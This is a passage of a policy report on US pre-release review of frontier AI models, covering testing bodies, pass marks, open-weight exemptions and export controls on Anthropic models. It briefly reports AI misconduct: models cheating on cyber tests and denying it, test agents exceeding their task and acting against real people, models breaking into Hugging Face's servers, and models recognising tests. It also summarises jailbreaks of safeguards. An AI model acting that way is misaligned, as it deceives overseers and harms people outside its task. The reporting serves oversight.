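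Their main argument is that many of the risks come from how a company works. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that knows how to make them. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss the combination.

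They argue that a developer running a closed model for hundreds of millions of people is more like a bank than a drugmaker. Regulators can examine drugs one at a time because a maker's later actions seldom make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. But they supervise a bank as a whole institution because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. If models well behind the frontier became able to help build biological weapons, small companies could have dangerous models that a spending threshold would not cover, and they admit that they have no very good solution to this.

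Once the government has identified the company, it still has to decide which of the company's actions a pre-release review should examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports, with an extra disclosure for any major decision likely to increase capability substantially or add serious risk. This would replace arguments about what counts as a new model with arguments about what counts as a major decision.

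SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, combines the two approaches, using training compute to determine who is a frontier developer and revenue to determine which of them have heavier duties. Revenue is a weaker guide than research spending, because a well-funded start-up with no product could spend billions on training, earn almost nothing, and so avoid the heavier duties.

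### The closed-model limit

The June order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework excludes open models and includes a clause stating that nothing in it restricts them after release. The administration has given no public reason for the exclusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that officials seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition.

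The usual safety argument is against exempting open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and keep the models for ever. Nolan also noted that the exemption seems to exclude from review the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. A voluntary review works only on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and officials are considering other measures against Chinese models, such as restrictions on their use. Hoefer's argument is sound for Chinese models, but it does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers such as Nvidia, which could volunteer.

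The exemption leaves those developers with fewer obstacles, which helps any that are trying to catch up with the leaders. But customers may come to prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved, and Nolan found companies unsure whether they could submit an open-weight model voluntarily.

Officials treated the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August briefing, they told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell. About a week later, WIRED reported that they were almost certain to revise the framework. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) says the change would "reverse, or at least soften" the earlier position.

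According to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED report, a White House official expected the framework to include open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials worried that recognising only closed models would discourage American companies from developing open ones. They also acknowledged that up to 30 days of testing could hold back development. The proposed threshold is at least more concrete than "state-of-the-art", because testers can compare a new model directly with existing ones.

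No public evidence shows that the extension has happened. The records withheld in October run to mid-September and include only the July version of the framework, so officials had probably not amended it by then. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that the exemption may become harder to defend as open models approach the cyber skills of closed ones.

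### What counts as a release

The June order's window of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which is before the public can use it. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the US government.

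The earlier example, in which partners receive a model on 1 October and the public on 1 December, gives this timeline under the signed order:

| Date | Event | Place in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The government can begin its review | The window of up to 30 days opens |
| 1 October | Trusted partners receive the model | The window closes |
| 1 December | The public can use the model | The order sets no date or time limit for this step |

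The public would wait 91 days from the start of the review, although the review lasts no more than 30. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned clients of the law firm Fenwick about this gap in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and advised them not to promise features that depend on getting an unreleased model the day it comes out.

The partner phase has varied in length. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview by 7 April 2026, and about nine weeks later the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to partners on 26 June and released it to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. Both cases came before the framework, and neither delay would have counted toward the order's 30-day window. If a developer skips the partner phase, the window presumably ends on the day of the public launch, but the order does not cover that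 case.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers a release depends on where the model becomes available. The Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. A developer does this by supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges, for example through an API or a download. A US-only launch does not count, so a developer can delay its European duties by launching in Europe later. A preview for selected partners probably counts if one of them is a European bank using the model in its business.

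Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. In the example, lending the model to government testers in September would not be a deployment, but giving it to a power company in October so the company could search its own software for flaws probably would be. In that case, the developer would have to meet California's publication duties two months before the public launch.

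### How organisations become trusted partners

Before the June order, developers chose their own early users. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI through a similar one called Daybreak. In July the administration was taking over that choice, according to two people cited in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. Both accounts can be accurate if officials clear the early users without formally approving the release.

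OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was starting the preview of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. This and the withheld emails about partners drawn from customer lists suggest that a developer proposes some of its customers, officials review the list, and the developer gets an email with the names they accept.

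De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had early access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Being chosen can be worth a lot of money, because a business may fall behind if its rival gets the model first. A delay that affects every company equally changes little, as Hayes and colleagues point out.

The Center for American Progress gives an extreme example of the favouritism that secrecy could hide, in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence of anything like this, and a party committee would hardly serve the purposes the order sets for selecting partners.

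### Hard cases

Developers constantly update released models by adjusting the weights, combining one model with another or changing the surrounding software. The June order does not define when an updated model counts as a new one. If the order applies to every version that passes the threshold, even a small repair to a covered model could require another review, which might do more harm than good. Hayes and colleagues note that when an update fixes a security flaw, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for that time.

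California's publication duty applies to new frontier models and to substantially modified versions of existing ones. This exempts small fixes, but what counts as substantial is open to dispute. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, everything a developer does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. For the June order, officials could reasonably ask to see an update only if it made the model noticeably better at hacking. It is not publicly known whether the framework contains such a rule.

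An American open-weight model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview would meet the June order's test if Mythos Preview is above the classified threshold, as seems likely, because the order mentions only cyber capabilities. But the framework, as sources describe it, covers only closed models and would leave this one out. California treats putting the weights online as deployment, because anyone who downloads them can copy and modify the model. The EU's 10^25 threshold also applies to open-weight models. If the administration drops the closed-model limit, it will have to adapt the window too. A company that posts its weights online gives them to everybody at once, so there may be no partner phase for the review to precede.

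A model can also affect the outside world without being released. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and the model finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. The June order would not require the developer to tell the government, because the framework is voluntary. The order's window is counted back from a planned release to partners, so no window applies to a model that stays inside the company. The developer could still ask officials whether the model is covered.

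State and European law are also weakest on models used only inside the company that developed them. The recitals of the AI Act exclude a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. California law does not count a model as deployed if it has no outside users, although SB 53 gives large developers some duties concerning internal use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July included an unreleased one, which suggests that the danger is more than theoretical. Internal use is the strongest argument for regulating companies by their spending, since a company above the threshold would have the same duties whether it sold a model or kept it.

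A released model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if users give it more time to think, connect it to other software or run many copies together. For example, a model might score just below the government's threshold when testers run it alone. Six months later, a security company might link fifty copies to a tool that scans for vulnerabilities, and the combination might score well above the threshold. The training compute would be unchanged. Because the developer would not have released or modified anything, neither the June order's window nor California's duty to publish a new report would apply.

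De Mooy would have reviewers examine the whole system, including the tools and data it can reach, and hold whoever assembled it responsible. This addresses the source of the danger, but it could extend a review meant for a few developers to thousands of businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular reports would be easier to administer, because each large developer would disclose any major new capabilities it had found in the models it trains, stores or runs. Reporting would work better for closed models than for open ones, because developers can watch how people use a closed model but may never learn what others have built with an open-weight one.

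## What government testers do and what their tests can show

A capability threshold works only if somebody can measure the capability. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, already test new models and publish some of their findings. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model. The NSA's benchmark under the June order is secret, so the work of these two bodies is the best available guide to what a government test can reveal.

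### CAISI's access to American models

Since May 2026 CAISI has had testing agreements with five American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That total may also include models already on sale, so the number of pre-release evaluations may be smaller. The announcement does not state a minimum length for a test or a consequence for a bad result.

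Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary version to write code that exploits a software flaw and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the code. Someone who stole the model's weights or found a way around the safeguards would be able to use any such ability.

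The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, may require material that the government cannot put on an ordinary server. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

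CAISI has had little money for this work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, put its funding in mid-2025 at $10 million a year and its budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo proposed an enlarged centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the setup cost would go on secure computers, because some tests require the model's weights and foreign spies would target a government machine that held them. Without a secure enough facility, the memo warned, the risk of theft would be too high for the centre to hold the weights.

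On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began to change their vocabulary. NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) now carries a notice about the change. By mid-October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main tasks have changed little since 2025.

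The public can read more about CAISI's tests of Chinese models than about its tests of American ones. In its 2026 notices of CAISI evaluations, NIST names three individual models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all of them Chinese. Their weights are open, so CAISI could test them without an agreement with their developers. Results for unreleased American models mostly stay with the government and the developer.

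### How CAISI's work relates to the NSA's benchmark

CAISI still leads the government's unclassified evaluations. Its current mandate, published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also requires it to work with other agencies, including the intelligence agencies, on evaluation methods and evaluations. CAISI could therefore supply tasks for the NSA's benchmark or compare results with the NSA. Nothing published so far shows that it does either.

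The two bodies do cooperate on a related subject. In October the NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined CAISI, CISA and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage incidents involving advanced AI. The announcement does not cover the benchmark.

The NSA's tests overlap only partly with CAISI's, which also cover biological and chemical weapons. A developer worried about biological risks would still have to go to CAISI. For hacking, it might give both access to the same model without knowing whether the NSA would take CAISI's result into account.

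### The British institute and its dependence on Washington

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry. It was set up in 2023, and by December 2025 it had studied the capabilities of more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October 2026 the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

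A voluntary tester can easily lose its access, as an episode in September showed. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute had typically tested such models before release. This time, according to a Politico article cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House's National Cyber Director's office asked both companies to withhold the models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official defended the request to Politico by pointing out that both companies were American, and said the administration had followed the same policy for each new frontier model. According to Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the purpose was to make sure that American systems were secure before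 partners received the models.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If that is right, the reversal answers the question about sharing with foreign governments, at least for Britain, though Conner still listed it as open two days later. By December the institute was publishing results from pre-release tests again. But a developer that wants a British evaluation now has to consider whether Washington might object, and no published rule sets out when it would.

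### What three British tests found

The AI Security Institute's published work includes tests of models' abilities, their safeguards and their conduct during testing. To test ability at hacking, the institute gave its cyber tests to open-weight and closed models and checked which earlier closed models the newest open-weight ones matched. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

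That result matters for the framework's closed-model limit. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model of similar skill could be expected between August and November. Defenders with early access would have until then to repair their systems. However, the gap can shrink because open models have improved or because closed ones have slowed down, and the figure alone does not show which.

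The second test measured safeguards. The institute's staff timed how long it took them to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The staff still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

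The second finding probably matters more for a release decision. Needing several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but hardly a criminal group, and anyone who finds a universal method can share it. The time measures one skilled team's effort, so it is much more useful for comparing models than for predicting when somebody will succeed after release.

In the third test, reported in July 2026, the AI Security Institute checked whether five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks by trying to get the answer in ways the task did not allow. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute used an automated monitor to find the attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

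Cheating makes a score harder to interpret. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file may get full marks for an attack it could not have carried out. But getting around the rules of a test is itself a useful skill for an attacker, so deleting those runs would lose information. So someone has to read the records of what the model did, which takes time.

### From a test result to a standard

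None of these results is a standard, because none automatically triggers any action. To turn a result into a standard, officials would have to specify the test, set a pass mark and write a rule for what happens when a model passes or fails. The institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview, described earlier, shows how much depends on each choice, since the model finished the simulated 32-step attack in three of its ten attempts.

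To set a fixed test, officials would have to choose the tasks and also decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and whether people may help it. Two teams that run the same 32 steps with different tools could get quite different scores for the same model.

The pass mark is harder to choose. Three possible marks for the simulated attack would sort the models like this:

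| A model is covered if it | Mythos Preview (22 steps on average) | Claude Opus 4.6 (16 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| averages at least 15 steps | Covered | Covered |
| averages at least 20 steps | Covered | Not covered |
| finishes at least half its attempts | Not covered | Not covered |

The scores alone give no reason to choose one cutoff over another. Officials would need an argument about harm, for example about how many steps a model must complete alone before an unskilled criminal could use it against a real company.

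They would also have to allow for chance, because a dangerous model can easily pass a test of only a few attempts. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of such tests, yet an attacker using it would succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88% of the time.

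The last step is to set a rule for how officials respond to a test result. They might ask for a longer review, require a repair, limit the first users to selected partners or do nothing. They would also have to decide who can dispute the result. Without such a rule, a developer may learn its score and still not know whether it can launch.

Very little of this exists in public:

| Arrangement | Fixed test | Pass mark | Rule for what follows |
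|---|---|---|---|
| The June order | Classified | Classified | A developer may offer a covered model for up to 30 days; no published rule for a worrying result |
| CAISI's agreements | No single test announced | None announced | Developers may improve the model voluntarily |
| The British institute | Descriptions of some tests | None announced | Developers may improve the model voluntarily |
| NIST's evaluation guidance | Advice on designing and running tests | None | None |

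The most developed public part of this work is NIST's guidance on testing methods. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft advises evaluators on how to define what they want to measure, choose and run a benchmark, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the practices are voluntary.

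A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, addresses chance variation in test scores. It recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their figures. It demonstrates one family of statistical models on results from 22 frontier language models and three common benchmarks, where these statistical models often estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This would help officials decide whether a score just above a pass mark reflects more than chance, but not where to set the pass mark.

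Two newer drafts widen the range of tests. NIST AI 200-2 offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments, and comments on it closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, covers "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Comments on that draft are open until 22 February 2027, so a final text is unlikely before the spring.

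International guidance has the same gap. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, issued a best-practice document that does not cover how to interpret results. The document also excludes tests of safeguards and agents, although the network notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. It therefore does not fully cover simulated attacks on company networks, which are tests of agents and the kind of test most relevant to the June order.

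The missing pass marks could eventually come from industry. In October the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The British institute hopes that the best practice it develops with companies "could later inform formal technical standards". Neither effort has produced a standard yet.

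### The limits of a test before release

A review of up to 30 days is long enough for automated benchmarks, which a team can prepare in advance and run in parallel. Other tests take longer. To measure uplift, for example, researchers typically recruit volunteers, give the model to only some of them, and compare how the two groups perform on a task. A team that first sees a model a month before its launch could hardly do this well. Officials could reduce the problem by testing earlier versions, but the final version may behave differently.

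CAISI partly makes up for the short testing window by continuing to test after release, which its agreements allow. This works best for closed models, because the developer can still withdraw them. The British institute wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. A review tied to the launch would come too late for those risks, however long it lasted.

Test results also depend on the tools testers have. A success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a failure proves much less, because someone may later find better instructions, connect the model to better software or give it more time. NAAIMES lists the design of this surrounding software, known as scaffolding, among the complications of testing agents. A low score is therefore best read as the least the model can do, and should be reported with the date and a description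 of the tools used.

More realistic conditions would make a failure more informative, but they also bring dangers. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. The institute had given them internet access because an attacker would have it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. A pause that long would take up an entire 30-day review.

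A model might also recognise that it is being tested. That would matter most when testers want to know how it will behave, since good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being watched is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored were weakening. Testers therefore need other evidence to support a clean result, such as records of how the model behaves once people are using it.

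Because the NSA keeps its tests secret, no outsider can detect whether the tasks are too easy, out of date or wrongly scored. There are good reasons to hide the tasks themselves. A developer that had seen them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the attacks the government fears most would help an enemy.

De Mooy's comparison with encryption controls suggests, though, that testers can hide the questions without hiding everything else. In July NIST started a testing programme that keeps its test data hidden so that models aren't exposed to it in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST also published answers to common questions about how the programme works. The programme begins with models that process both images and text, so it can't replace a hacking benchmark. But the NSA could similarly publish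 its scoring method, the number of attempts and the general kinds of task while keeping the tasks secret.

### A proposal for independent assessors

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published a proposal by Mingyan Liu that also addresses the secrecy. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that with both jobs in one office, no outside expert can catch an error.

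Liu proposes that the Department of War appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision, as it does under FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services.

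Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A power company could check in advance whether it was eligible, and a company that officials turned down could point to the criterion it thought it met.

The assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They would also work in secret, so Congress and the public would have to trust a second closed institution as well as the first. Even so, a second team would be a real safeguard against mistakes, because it could run the same tasks and report a different score without revealing any questions.

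Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable, because the centres already have contracts and staff. Time may be harder to find than money. If the assessors had to wait for the NSA to finish, both teams would have to fit their work into the same 30 days, or the developer would have to agree to a longer review. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark on models already on the market before a new one arrived.

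## Whether a voluntary review amounts to a licence

The June order gives officials no power to stop a release over a worrying test result. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a third at the White House's request. Critics concluded that the United States now licenses its most powerful AI models, which the White House denies.

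### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, the British AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

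Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) and Protect Democracy both say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

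The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

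Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company ran the same material through other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. The paper adds that CAISI, part of the department that sent the letter, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These results weaken the case for the directive, although officials might reasonably have feared that one bypass would lead to others that gave access to the model's more dangerous abilities.

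On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list at any time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

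By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). After the controls ended, Anthropic still coordinated with the government on which further partners could have Mythos 5. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported on 11 July that only some "trusted" American organisations could use it.

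### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the administration its next model since before the directive against Anthropic. A source told Axios that on 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

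The preview began on 26 June with a small group of partners. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. It said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

By OpenAI's own measure, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of "Critical", the most dangerous class of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Axios' source nevertheless said the government had intervened because the model's capability was "Mythos-like".

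CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported, citing one source, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch the next day. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies.

*Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the event much as the source had, saying it had received a green light from US government leadership. Altman said in the same week that the company had made many changes during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent. He did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable,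 fair and quick".

### How export controls can reach a hosted model

Congress gave the Commerce Department its modern export powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them to administer the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending any of these abroad is an export. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

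BIS normally publishes lists of what it controls, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public comment. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Lutnick sent one to Anthropic.

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.

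Applying either to a closed model is difficult because the user never receives the model. A person in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The government therefore needs a theory of what crossed the border, and lawyers have discussed three:

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
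|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, or anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter restricts whole models, including their harmless answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

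Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the directive, before the letter became public. He thought the model weights fit the framework best, but controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. He also thought the government could arguably treat some of the models' answers as controlled technology, because attack code might be information necessary for using a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter names the two models but identifies no controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

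The remaining possibility is that access itself is the export, which is how the letter defines it. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions are still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power. A bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means, but the agency's own opinions are stronger evidence.

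The government might answer that access to a model can leak its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an ordinary conversation with a model count as a release of its technology. The comparison is good, but it applies only to foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

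Lawyers also question the directive's scope. The military-intelligence regulation applies to named countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

In a letter, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that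 an "is informed" letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). That answer may be enough for the military-intelligence regulation, but it is weaker for the emerging-technology power, because Congress attached a separate procedure to that power.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its legal software on Fable 5, lost access to the model because it employs developers in Canada. It took these questions to the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, claiming that the directive exceeds the export-control act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The company also argues that no current export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). It asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against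 enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

The department lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case seems to have been reported since. The government can now argue that the case is moot because Legion has its model back. Legion could reply that a defendant does not normally escape judgment by voluntarily stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to resume it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June supports that argument, since he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. But the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Without a ruling, BIS can try the same theory on another model.

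### The argument that the government licenses models

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the directive the start of an AI licensing regime within days of its arrival. The fullest version of the argument comes from Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article on de facto licensing after the administration had finished the framework. "No single step creates a licensing regime," he writes, "but together they amount to one." His case can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

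1. A licence is a permission without which release is in practice impossible.
2. The government has shown that it can stop a release.
3. Developers now wait for the government's word before they release.
4. Therefore the government licenses models.

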